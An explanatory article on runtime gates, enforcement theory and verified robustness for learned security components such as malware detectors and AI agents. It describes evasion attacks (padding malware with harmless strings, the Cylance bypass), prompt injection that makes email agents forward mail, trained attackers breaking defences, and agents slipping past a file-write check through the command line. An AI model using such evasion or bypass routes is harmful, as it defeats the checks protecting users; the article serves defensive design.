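# Runtime invariants and constraints on learned components in security systems

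## What is a runtime constraint on a learned component?

Security software increasingly contains learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A runtime constraint limits what a learned component may output, or what its output may cause, while the system is running. For instance, a company might let a trained model pick out malicious files but forbid the system to remove anything from the operating system's own folders without a person's approval, however high the model's score. Anyone can read this short written rule, but nobody can tell what the model will do with every file by inspecting the very large set of numbers that make it up.

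### The decisions that models now make

Malware detectors, for example, combine hand-written and learned components. Vendors keep their designs secret, but in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) infer a common three-stage design. The first stage checks a file for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Ordinary code can match these in hundredths of a second. In the second stage, a trained model scores the file's code and metadata without running it. The detector passes files that score below a lower threshold and classifies those above an upper threshold as malware. Files that score between the two go to a sandbox, an isolated environment where the system runs them and another model scores their behaviour.

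Spam filters and phishing detectors are classifiers of the same general kind. Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. In fraud prevention, several US state agencies relied on the face recognition service ID.me to check claims for unemployment benefit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the service counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Models are also used in access control, which determines who may open what. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which a trained model grants or denies each request. Models are used for this because a large cloud service has too many users and resources for an administrator to list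 every rule.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output is an action. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that read and write files, run commands, fetch web pages and start other agents. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who launched the agent.

### When no second decision follows

A classifier that only raises a flag on an analyst's screen can be wrong at modest cost, since the analyst still has to act. Other systems act on the model's output directly. "High-trust inference path" is a useful description of that arrangement, though not a standard term: a route from an input, through a model, to a real effect on which the system acts without a second decision. ("Inference" is the trade's word for running a trained model.)

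A detector might score every new file on a company's computers and, without human approval, quarantine the suspicious ones by moving them to a place where they cannot run. Some commercial products work similarly. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a "full automation" setting for Defender for Endpoint, which acts on whatever the investigation has found malicious without asking for approval. This is attractive because malware spreads while an approval request waits. Full automation is the default for customer accounts created since August 2020 that have not defined their own device groups, and Microsoft's guide to configuring attack disruption recommends it. The company reports that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings, though some of the gap may come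 from differences between the customers who chose each setting.

The other example is an email agent that reads a user's inbox, looks things up in the user's files and sends replies on its own. Its mistakes are harder to repair than a wrongly quarantined file, which an administrator can restore, because nobody can recall a message that a stranger has already read.

### Attackers choose the inputs

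The detector's characteristic problem is the evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it but the input keeps its harmful function. Ponte and colleagues explain that an attacker can append bytes to a Windows program file, fill its unused gaps or add new sections without changing how the program runs.

The email agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email through the same channel, as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which injected text could make a model inside an email client forward messages to an attacker's inbox or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list.

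A detector or filter can err in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Suppose 10,000 files arrive in a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1% catches 95 malicious files and lets 5 run. It also quarantines 99 of the 9,900 harmless files, so more than half of the files it quarantines are harmless. Raising the threshold might cut the false-block rate to 0.1%, or about 10 harmless files, but raise the miss rate to 20%, which lets 20 malicious files run. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and security work needs both rates to be very low.

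Both rates also depend on who supplied the inputs. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) built a research detector that missed 12.5% of malware. They then added 20 entries typical of harmless software to the list of Windows functions that each malicious program declares, without removing any, and the detector missed 70%. When they submitted real altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, an average of 54.5% fewer products raised an alarm. These were tests of static detection, so a later stage that watches the program run might still have caught the altered malware. But complete misses do occur in the field. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal recognised at first.

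For language models the gap between tests can be wider still. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, took one open model with an existing defence against prompt injection trained into it. A basic attack that adapted to the model succeeded 5.5% of the time. Then they trained a second model for the sole purpose of breaking the first, gave it ten tries at each example, and it succeeded on 94.0% of them. Against the same model with no defence the figure was 97.9%. Anyone who had stopped at the basic attack would have thought the defence nearly solved the problem. (Their own training method cut the trained attacker's success to 9.0%, a large improvement that still leaves a determined attacker a way in.)

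Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that security is a negative requirement. The designer has to show that no unauthorised use can happen, which means anticipating every threat. Normal use does not expose the flaws, because normal users seldom try the improper routes. Testing can reveal flaws, but passing the tests does not show that there are none. With a learned component, the designer usually cannot rely on reading the code either.

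### Invariants, gates and the reference monitor

The alternative is to state what must never happen and make the surrounding system prevent it. Such a statement is an invariant, which must hold at every moment of operation or for every input. *AI Security Invariants* (Farris and Septon, 2026) gives the example that all of a company's model computation must take place inside the European Union. For the detector, an invariant might be that no operating-system file goes into quarantine without a person's approval. For the email agent, it might be that no message containing a customer's bank details goes to an outside address. The policy is the full set of rules the system must obey. An invariant states the result the designers want, and a constraint is a limit they place on the learned component to get it.

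A monitor observes a running system and reports violations. A gate decides, before an action takes effect, whether to allow, block or replace it. Much of the literature calls both "monitors", but a monitor only reports an email agent's leak, while a gate can prevent it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) is a gate that intercepts a coding agent's requests to the operating system before the operating system executes them. According to Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, researchers usually require a gate to be sound, meaning that it never lets a violation of its policy through (a miss rate of zero), and transparent, meaning that it never alters behaviour that complies (a false-block rate of zero).

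The classic design for a gate is the reference monitor, which dates from the early 1970s and is defined by James Anderson's three criteria. The system must invoke it on every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. The idea survives as AC-25 in the US government's catalogue of security controls. However, CSF Tools' *AC-25* page shows that none of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines includes it, so an agency can meet all three without a reference monitor.

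Anderson's first criterion, complete mediation, requires every security-relevant action to pass through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Complete mediation is much easier to claim than to achieve. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with a built-in gate for agents, at first reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. A later count, made by enumerating the paths on the running system, found 59, of which 43 passed through a mediation mechanism, and the author withdrew the earlier figure. Li and colleagues found a simpler gap in coding agents already on the market. The check on writing files was inside the file-writing tool, so an agent refused there could write the same file through the command line.

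The parts that must work for the guarantee to hold are called the trusted computing base. In *Kairos* (2026), a system that confines an agent and inspects everything leaving the confinement, these are the isolation layer, the gate and the host machine. The agent is deliberately excluded. The system is designed on the assumption that the agent may be fully hostile and may try to mislead the gate about what an action is for, and still no effect leaves without passing the gate. The main attraction of a runtime constraint is that, if the gate is sound and mediation is complete, the guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves, which nobody could vouch for. This advantage shrinks when the gate itself contains a model. *AgentBouncer* settles common requests by fixed rules but uses a language model to assess whether other requests are necessary and safe, and that model can be wrong too.

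### Three places for a rule

Designers can put a rule inside the model, around its output, or over the whole sequence of its actions.

The weakest constraint inside the model is an instruction in the prompt, the text that tells a language model how to behave. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's criteria. Training the model to obey makes violations rarer, but as Farris and Septon observe, a rule holds only with some probability if the model itself has to keep it. A stricter method builds the rule into the model's mathematical form. For example, a malware detector can be built so that adding material to a file never lowers its malware score. This method guarantees that the rule holds, but it works only for rules that the model's form can express.

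A rule around the output checks what the model produces without changing the model. Under Microsoft's intermediate setting for Defender, for example, the system may deal with most files by itself but needs approval for files in core folders such as the Windows directory. A request that nobody answers within seven days counts as refused. A designer can also restrict the model's options before it chooses. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes gates that replace an unsafe action after the model has chosen it from gates that offer the model only safe actions. For the email agent, the second kind might be a fixed list of permitted recipients. Saltzer and Schroeder advise listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and a user complains, whereas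 a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly for years.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared rules in these two places directly. The attacker, a language model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The result favours rules around the output, but the task suited them because code can look for a few known secrets far more easily than it can tell whether an email is misleading or a file is dangerous.

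Some violations appear only across a sequence of actions. The email agent may be allowed to open a confidential file and to write to an outside address, but doing one after the other can cause harm. To enforce a rule about the sequence, a gate needs memory. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a gate whose memory is the set of tools the agent may currently use. Trusted input, such as a user's request, can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted material removes certain tools. The detector could also have a rule of this type, such as a limit of 20 quarantined files an hour across the company, so that a faulty model update cannot disable every machine within a few hours. Memory lets a gate enforce more rules, although there are some that no gate can enforce. Rules that use memory can also make an agent less useful. If the email agent loses its permission to send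 whenever it opens a stranger's message, then an agent whose job is to answer strangers has to go back to its user before every reply.

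## Which rules can a runtime gate enforce?

A gate can use a record of what has already happened, but it has no information about what will happen next. It therefore cannot enforce some policies, however well engineers build it, and research since 2000 has worked out which ones.

### Runs, bad prefixes and safety properties

The theory describes a system's behaviour as a run, a sequence of actions in the order they take effect. In one run, the email agent might read a message, open a file and send a reply. Runs can be infinite, since a mail server or an agent may have no planned end. A prefix is the part of a run up to some point. For most purposes, a policy is the set of runs that comply with it.

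Some policies do not fit even this broad description. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), the starting point of the theory, gives information flow as the example. Suppose a company wants nothing in the agent's outgoing mail to depend on the salary file. Nobody can tell from a single run whether this holds. A reply proposing a meeting on Thursday leaks something only if the agent would have proposed another day had the salaries been different. Checking this would mean comparing the run with others that never took place, and a gate has only the current run. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule that a gate can check, such as forbidding the agent to send anything once it has opened the salary file, but the gate then also blocks harmless messages.

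A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. An observer can therefore recognise each violation at some finite point. For example, the rule that no operating-system file goes into quarantine without a person's approval is a safety property, because the bad prefix ends with the unapproved quarantine. The rule that a person eventually reviews every quarantined file is instead a liveness property, which means that any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Even if a file has waited a year, a review tomorrow would make the run compliant.

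Adding a deadline of 24 hours turns the review rule into a safety property, because a violation now happens at a definite moment. A gate that works by refusing actions still cannot enforce the rule, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone can be denied a resource. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the program.

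### What stopping a program can achieve

Schneider studied gates whose only response is to end the program when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems belong to this class. He showed that such a gate can enforce only safety properties.

Any policy that a runtime gate can enforce is a safety property, because it must meet three conditions. The gate judges one run at a time, which excludes policies such as information flow. The program might halt at any moment, so the gate can never allow a temporary violation, even if a later action would repair it. And if the gate rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. But some safety properties can't be enforced, as the deadline example shows, because a gate may lack the control it needs over the program or its surroundings.

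Schneider represented enforceable policies as security automata, machines that move between states as actions occur. His automaton for "send nothing after reading a file" has two states. In the initial state the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the automaton to the other state, which has no transition for sending. The gate runs the automaton alongside the program and checks each proposed action against it. If the automaton has a transition for the action, the program proceeds; otherwise the gate stops the program. Several gates running together enforce all their policies at once, so designers can write a large policy as a collection of small automata.

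In another of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. An automaton can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who halts has not produced a bad prefix.

What a gate can enforce has to be judged by transparency as well as soundness, because soundness alone is easy to achieve. A gate that refuses everything is sound for every policy that permits doing nothing. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) call enforcement that guarantees only soundness "conservative", and they note that a gate can enforce any property this way, though often not usefully.

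### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues also studied what a gate gains from having more responses. Their edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It can therefore delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Their main example is a market in which an agent takes apples and must pay for them, in either order. Suppose the agent takes three apples without having paid. A gate that can only allow the action or stop the program risks either letting the agent leave without paying or stopping an agent that was about to pay. The edit automaton instead withholds the action. If the agent's next action is to pay for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. If the agent does something else, the automaton issues a warning and drops the transaction, so observers outside the system see only completed purchases.

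For runs that end, this technique can enforce every policy that a computer can check on a single run. The automaton withholds everything until the run so far is compliant, then releases it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to runs that never end. The technique works there for policies called infinite renewal properties, under which a compliant infinite run has infinitely many compliant prefixes and a violating one has only finitely many. Each compliant prefix gives the automaton a chance to release what it holds. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

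The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens does not qualify if there are several resources. A program could always open another resource before it closes the last one. This run is compliant because the program eventually closes each resource. But after the first action, at least one resource is always open, so the automaton would withhold the program's actions forever.

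### When actions cannot be undone

Holding an action back works only if the program can continue without the action's real result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a gate cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether it should have sent the email. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions by the control a gate has over them. A gate can both suppress and insert some actions, such as opening a file. It can insert a delay before a request but cannot remove a delay that the program causes. It can suppress an email but cannot write one on the program's behalf. It can only observe other actions, such as the passing of time in Schneider's example.

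The 2003 paper shows that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like a gate that can only stop the program, if the gate must pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next one and the program might attempt any sequence of actions. An agent with tools usually meets the first condition because it reads the result of one call before choosing the next. The second usually holds too, because engineers can rarely prove that a learned component will never attempt certain sequences. Such proofs are sometimes possible for an ordinary program. For instance, if engineers have added a closing step at every exit, a gate can safely let a resource stay open for a while.

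In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) defines a gate for AI agents so that any action it allows takes effect immediately and permanently. The gate receives the list of actions that have already taken effect, the action the agent now proposes, and the answers to a fixed set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the recipient is on the approved list". The policy applies only to actions that take effect, which excludes blocked actions.

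Ray's central theorem assumes that the predicates are exact, meaning they are always right. It also assumes that the policy permits at least one run, since no gate can satisfy a policy that forbids everything, including doing nothing. Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for values such as a user's name, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient where a rule needs one.

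One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate when the policy is a safety property and the memory can track it. The gate updates its record after each action that takes effect, and it refuses exactly those actions that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. This stops every violation, because any run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix. The gate never interferes with a compliant run, because such a run has no bad prefixes.

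For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some violating run has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes also begins a compliant run. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of the violating run one by one. At each step, the gate cannot distinguish this run from a compliant one, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the entire violating run, which contradicts soundness.

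A sound and transparent gate needs enough memory to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, because running it on any finite sequence of actions shows which kind the sequence is. Transparency ensures that the gate allows every action in a good prefix, and soundness ensures that it stops every bad prefix.

The theorem should be read with soundness in its usual sense, that the whole run complies, because the proof depends on it. Ray's formal definition requires only that no bad prefix takes effect, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for any liveness property. Ray also shows that a gate cannot reliably enforce anything beyond safety properties by making random choices or substituting actions. A good substitute may still serve the user better than a refusal.

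Ray gives the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of what the theorem excludes. When an agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it if a confirmation will follow, because the run is compliant, but a sound gate must block it if the agent will read email forever instead, because the run is a violation. The gate must allow or block the payment before either happens, with the same information in both cases, so it cannot be both sound and transparent.

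An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. If the confirmation comes from the recipient's bank, it will never arrive, because the gate has not sent the payment. And if every payment needed its own confirmation, an edit automaton could not enforce the rule when payments overlapped, just as it cannot when resources overlap. A designer can instead enforce a similar rule that is a safety property, which allows no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it also refuses a second payment made before the first is confirmed, even if the bank would have confirmed the second.

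### A daily cap, step by step

A spending cap is a rule that a gate can enforce exactly. Ray's version limits the total that an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Take a cap of 1,000. For each combination of recipient and day, the gate stores a running total *s*, which starts at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer of *v*, the gate computes *s* + *v*. If the result exceeds 1,000, the gate blocks the transfer and leaves *s* unchanged. Otherwise it allows the transfer and replaces *s* with *s* + *v*. Suppose the agent proposes four transfers to the same recipient on the same day:

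| Proposed transfer | Total before | *s* + *v* | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 600 | allow | 600 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | block | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | allow | 1,000 |

The total stays at 900 after the third proposal because no money moved. Schneider's gate would have ended the program at that point and still counted as transparent, since transparency applies only to runs that comply throughout. In Ray's model, the gate has to allow the final 100 because its decisions depend only on actions that took effect, and a run of 600, 300 and 100 is compliant.

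In this example, a gate that stored only the size of the latest transfer would fail the condition on memory. It would allow all four transfers because each is below 1,000, even though they total 1,200. Rewriting the gate's rules could not fix this, because its memory cannot represent the sum.

The date must come from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied it, the agent could give a transfer tomorrow's date and gain a fresh allowance. Each day has its own counter, so the gate never has to reset an old one. Amounts must not be negative, because a transfer of minus 500 would make room for more spending. The same design works for the malware detector's limit of 20 quarantined files an hour, with one counter for each hour and each file counting as one.

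### Can a rule ever block anything?

A gate can perfectly enforce a useless policy. For example, no sequence of actions can trigger a rule that blocks a transfer only when the day's total is both above 1,000 and below 500. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it rules out at least one finite sequence of actions, and asks whether a program can check this before anyone deploys the policy. This is the most basic test an error-checking tool for policies would run.

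The answer depends on what the rules may do with counters. If they may use two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every policy. Ray's proof starts from the Minsky machine, a simple computer with two such counters and a list of instructions. By a classic result, no program can determine for every Minsky machine whether it ever halts. Ray converts each machine into a policy under which every action of a certain kind carries out one instruction, and halting counts as a violation. The policy can block something only if the machine halts, so a program that could check every policy could also determine for every machine whether it halts.

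Any tool that checks policies written in such a rich language will therefore sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. The gate can still enforce the policy, because at each step it only has to carry out one instruction and see whether the result is a violation.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which the check always gives an answer. Counters may only go up, and a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number. A rule about one recipient may not refer to another recipient's counter. These restrictions reduce the number of cases the checker must consider. With a cap of 1,000, all totals above 1,000 have the same consequences, so the checker needs only 1,002 cases, one for each total from 0 to 1,000 and one for anything larger. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because if a sequence of transfers breaks the cap for someone, the transfers to that person alone would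 break it.

The resulting problem is in PSPACE, so a program can solve it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy. The program may run for a very long time in the worst case, but it will finish with a correct answer. The restricted language can express spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to log in before opening a file, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

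A small extension, letting rules compare two running totals, can destroy this guarantee. An example is a rule that an agent may never pay out more than it has received. Both totals only go up, but the difference between them goes up and down like a counter in a Minsky machine. Ray warns that such comparisons can bring back the undecidable case. Designers who want policies they can check automatically therefore have a reason to prefer plain caps, even where a comparison would be closer to what they want.

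### What the theorem assumes

Exact predicates are easy to provide for the cap, which needs only addition and a comparison. Another of Ray's rules forbids the agent from emailing personal data to anyone not on the approved list. Checking the list is simple, but no exact test exists for whether a text contains personal data, so the system has to rely on a judge, a learned model that evaluates the predicate and can be wrong. The theorem then no longer rules out violations. Ray's separate results for judges concern error rates. Misleading a judge does not help an attacker exceed the cap, because the cap does not use one.

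The theorem also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every transfer passes through the gate. If the email agent can also make payments through a bank's website, the gate's running total will be too low, and the cap will fail even though the gate decided correctly on every transfer that reached it. The gate must also handle transfers one at a time. If two transfers of 600 arrive together, a carelessly written gate may check both against a total of zero and allow both.

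Finally, a gate enforces the policy as written, which may not be what its author meant. The daily cap permits a transfer of 1,000 just before midnight and another just after. It also permits 1,000 to each of fifty accounts that belong to the same thief. If the author wanted to limit what a thief could take in one night, the policy is wrong, and no proof about the gate will reveal the mistake. Schneider recommends examining the policy by deriving its consequences or by running the automaton on invented scenarios. A trial with fifty recipients would show 50,000 leaving the account in a day, and the author could then cap the daily total across all recipients.

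## How can a rule be built into a security classifier?

A gate can limit how many files a malware detector quarantines, but it cannot determine which files are malicious, because no exact test for that exists. Designers leave that question to a trained model, but they can still constrain how its score changes when the input changes. For example, they can require that adding material to a file never lowers its malware score. A gate cannot check this rule, because the rule compares a file with a longer version of it and the gate has only the file that arrived. Designers therefore have to prove that the model follows the rule before they deploy it. Once proven, the rule is an invariant that holds for every possible file, including malware that nobody has written yet.

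### The game strings of 2019

In 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed what can happen without such a rule. It tested CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from a BlackBerry subsidiary that used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers appended harmless text strings from a video game to known malware, which still worked as before. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* reports that the product then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, including all of the top ten for May 2019. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the bypass's reported success rate at about 85% and Cylance's own estimate at 50%, and adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

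Attacks of this kind work on classifiers that let harmless features offset malicious ones. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for a suspicious feature, subtracts 0.1 for each string typical of harmless software, and raises an alarm if the score is zero or above. An attacker who adds 40 such strings lowers the score from 3 to −1 and avoids the alarm, although the suspicious feature is still there.

BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the attack was a universal bypass, saying it defeated one of the product's several protections in certain circumstances. The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with and adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. It also added checks to the parser, the code that extracts features from a file. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the particular strings Skylight had used, but thought the remaining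 features would almost certainly leave attackers enough room for similar tricks. A rule that adding to a file never lowers its score would instead prevent the whole class of attack.

### Around one sample, or for every input

Most research on robust classifiers has aimed for a weaker property called local robustness. A model is locally robust at a sample *x* if it gives the same verdict on every input *x*′ within a chosen distance ε of *x*. Researchers check this for each sample in a test set and report the share that passes. For example, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defined a distance between the tree structures of PDF files and trained a classifier to resist changes that are small by that measure.

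*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that makes 50 randomly altered copies of a program's features, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict. It uses the distribution of votes to calculate a radius within which the verdict should stay the same. The certificate applies only to that file and to changes within the radius.

This is a serious restriction for malware. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) contrast malware detection with image recognition. A scammer who alters a bank's logo to fool a spam filter has to keep the change small, or the victim will notice. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware author can add as many as the attack needs. In *Density Boosts Everything*, Tian, Kong and colleagues (2025) warn that detectors with certified robustness may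 still fail against aggressive attacks.

The other difficulty is that malware changes. A model that passes the local test on 95% of last year's samples may pass on far fewer of next year's, and an attacker can look for samples it fails on. Chen, Liao and colleagues therefore set out to train models with global robustness, meaning that a property holds for all inputs (*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, 2021). They also trained neural networks on local versions of the same properties, and on their largest dataset they found violations in all of these networks.

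### Five properties and what they prevent

In the notation of Chen and colleagues, an input *x* is a list of features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the classifier gives it a score *F*(*x*). A score of zero or more means "malicious". A function *g* converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each property is a statement about every possible pair of inputs *x* and *x*′:

| Property | If | then |
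|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature *j* | *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ and all other features are equal | *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*′) |
| Stability in feature *j* | all features other than *j* are equal | ∣*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)∣ ≤ *c* |
| High confidence, for a set *J* of low-cost features | all features outside *J* are equal and *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ δ | *F*(*x*′) ≥ 0 |
| Redundancy, for several groups of low-cost features | all features outside the groups are equal, at least one group is entirely unchanged, and *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ δ | *F*(*x*′) ≥ 0 |
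| Small neighbourhood | no feature differs by more than ε times its standard deviation | ∣*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)∣ ≤ *c* · ε |

A monotonicity rule, under which raising a feature's value can never lower the score, would have prevented the evasion with game strings. If every feature counts something suspicious and attackers can only add to the counts, they cannot lower the score. The rule can also run in the opposite direction. For a detector of spam accounts on Twitter, the researchers required that more followers never raise the score, because followers cost money. They confirmed this by collecting 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum and finding that prices rose with the number of followers.

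Stability limits how far an attacker can move the score by setting one feature to any value. The protection depends on the constant *c*. For the spam accounts, *c* was 8, and under the usual conversion a score of 8 means a probability above 99.9%. With this property alone, an attacker could still change a single feature and get an account classified as legitimate when the model had scored it as 99.9% likely to be spam. Lowering *c* to 2 strengthened the guarantee but reduced the share of spam accounts detected from 86.0% to 83.3%.

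The high-confidence property covers low-cost features, which an attacker can change without much time, effort or money, such as the number of links in a tweet. The model may use these features to decide borderline cases. But if it assigns an account at least a 98% probability of being malicious (δ = 0.98), changing them must not make it classify the account as harmless. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so the training method enforces the property by ensuring that such changes never lower a score by more than 3.9. For both Twitter detectors, the researchers assumed that the attacker would change only one low-cost feature at a time.

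The redundancy property addresses an attacker who changes several low-cost features. It sorts these features into groups. For example, one group contains the lengths of the user's name and profile, and another contains the number of tweets. To overturn a confident verdict, the attacker must change at least one feature in every group. The small-neighbourhood property limits the effect of changing all the features slightly at once. It resembles local robustness but must hold around every possible input, not just the samples in a test set.

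### Training until no counterexample remains

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a simplified detector for cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector's two features are whether the page uses WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run code at close to full speed, and how many web workers, or background threads, the page uses. Mining pages tend to use several workers, so the researchers require that additional workers never lower the score.

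The classifier is a list of clauses, each consisting of some threshold tests and a number. If an input passes all the tests in a clause, the classifier adds that number to the score. For instance, one clause adds −1.99 if a page does not use WebAssembly and has fewer than 1.5 workers. Training then repeats four steps:

1. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. Here it finds two pages that both use WebAssembly, one with a single worker and one with three, where the page with three has the lower score. A criminal could exploit this by starting workers that do nothing.
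2. The method expresses both scores in terms of the numbers in the clauses. In this example the first page's score is *R*₁ and the second page's is *R*₂.
3. It adds the constraint *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂, which also covers all other pairs of pages that satisfy the same two sets of clauses.
4. It retrains the classifier to fit the data as well as it can while obeying every constraint collected so far. Suppose the scores were 1.5 and 0.5. The nearest values that satisfy the constraint are 1.0 and 1.0, and further training may change both.

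The verifier then checks the new classifier and, in this example, finds no further violation, so training ends. A full-sized classifier goes through many such rounds. After each repair, the method adds another decision tree to improve accuracy and repairs the result again. The procedure always stops, but it can report failure if no classifier satisfies all the constraints it has collected.

The verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because the score depends only on which threshold tests an input passes. If the only tests are "uses WebAssembly" and "fewer than 1.5 workers", there are four kinds of page. With more features, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to list, so the verifier writes the problem as an integer linear program. This is a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns are whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

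Each threshold test becomes an unknown *p*, equal to 1 if the input passes, and each clause becomes an unknown *l*, equal to 1 if the input passes all its tests. The score is the sum of *l* × *R* over all clauses. Some inequalities rule out impossible inputs. For example, a page with fewer than 1.5 workers also has fewer than 2.5, so the unknown for the smaller threshold cannot exceed the unknown for the larger.

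The verifier makes a second copy of everything for *x*′ and adds inequalities that hold only if the rule is broken. For the cryptojacking rule, these require the second page to have more workers, the same use of WebAssembly and a lower score. A standard solver then looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input.

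### What the guarantees cost

A classifier that gives every input the same score satisfies all five properties, so the properties are useful only if the classifier still detects attacks. Chen and colleagues measured detection on 4,000 websites, some of them cryptojacking, on 40,000 Twitter accounts, and on 422,672 web addresses posted on Twitter. Their baseline was XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

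On the Twitter accounts, enforcing all five properties lowered the share of spam accounts detected from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the false-block rate from 2.3% to 2.4%. The researchers describe these changes as modest, but the miss rate rose from 13.0% to 18.4%, so about 40% more spam accounts got through. On the cryptojacking sites, with four properties enforced, the detector still found every malicious site in the test, but its false-block rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. That rate would be hard to accept on the open web, where the great majority of pages are harmless.

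In the web-address experiments, properties were enforced one at a time. With the high-confidence property enforced, the detector caught 97.6% of spam addresses, compared with 99.0% for the baseline, but its false-block rate rose from 1.5% to 5.4%. Leaving out the low-cost features would have been a simpler defence, but a detector trained without them caught only 79.9%, so enforcing the property preserved most of their benefit.

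Training also takes much longer. The baseline models trained in a minute, while the verified ones took a median of 25 minutes on the smallest dataset and three days on the largest. None of the verified models had more than ten trees. Commercial malware detectors are likely to be far larger, and these experiments do not show that the verifier would work at that size.

### Monotonic malware detectors

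Monotonicity takes much less work to enforce, because designers can build it in without a verifier. A model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results is monotonic if its weights are never negative. XGBoost can enforce monotonicity while building each tree. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues used this option on 1.1 million Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018).

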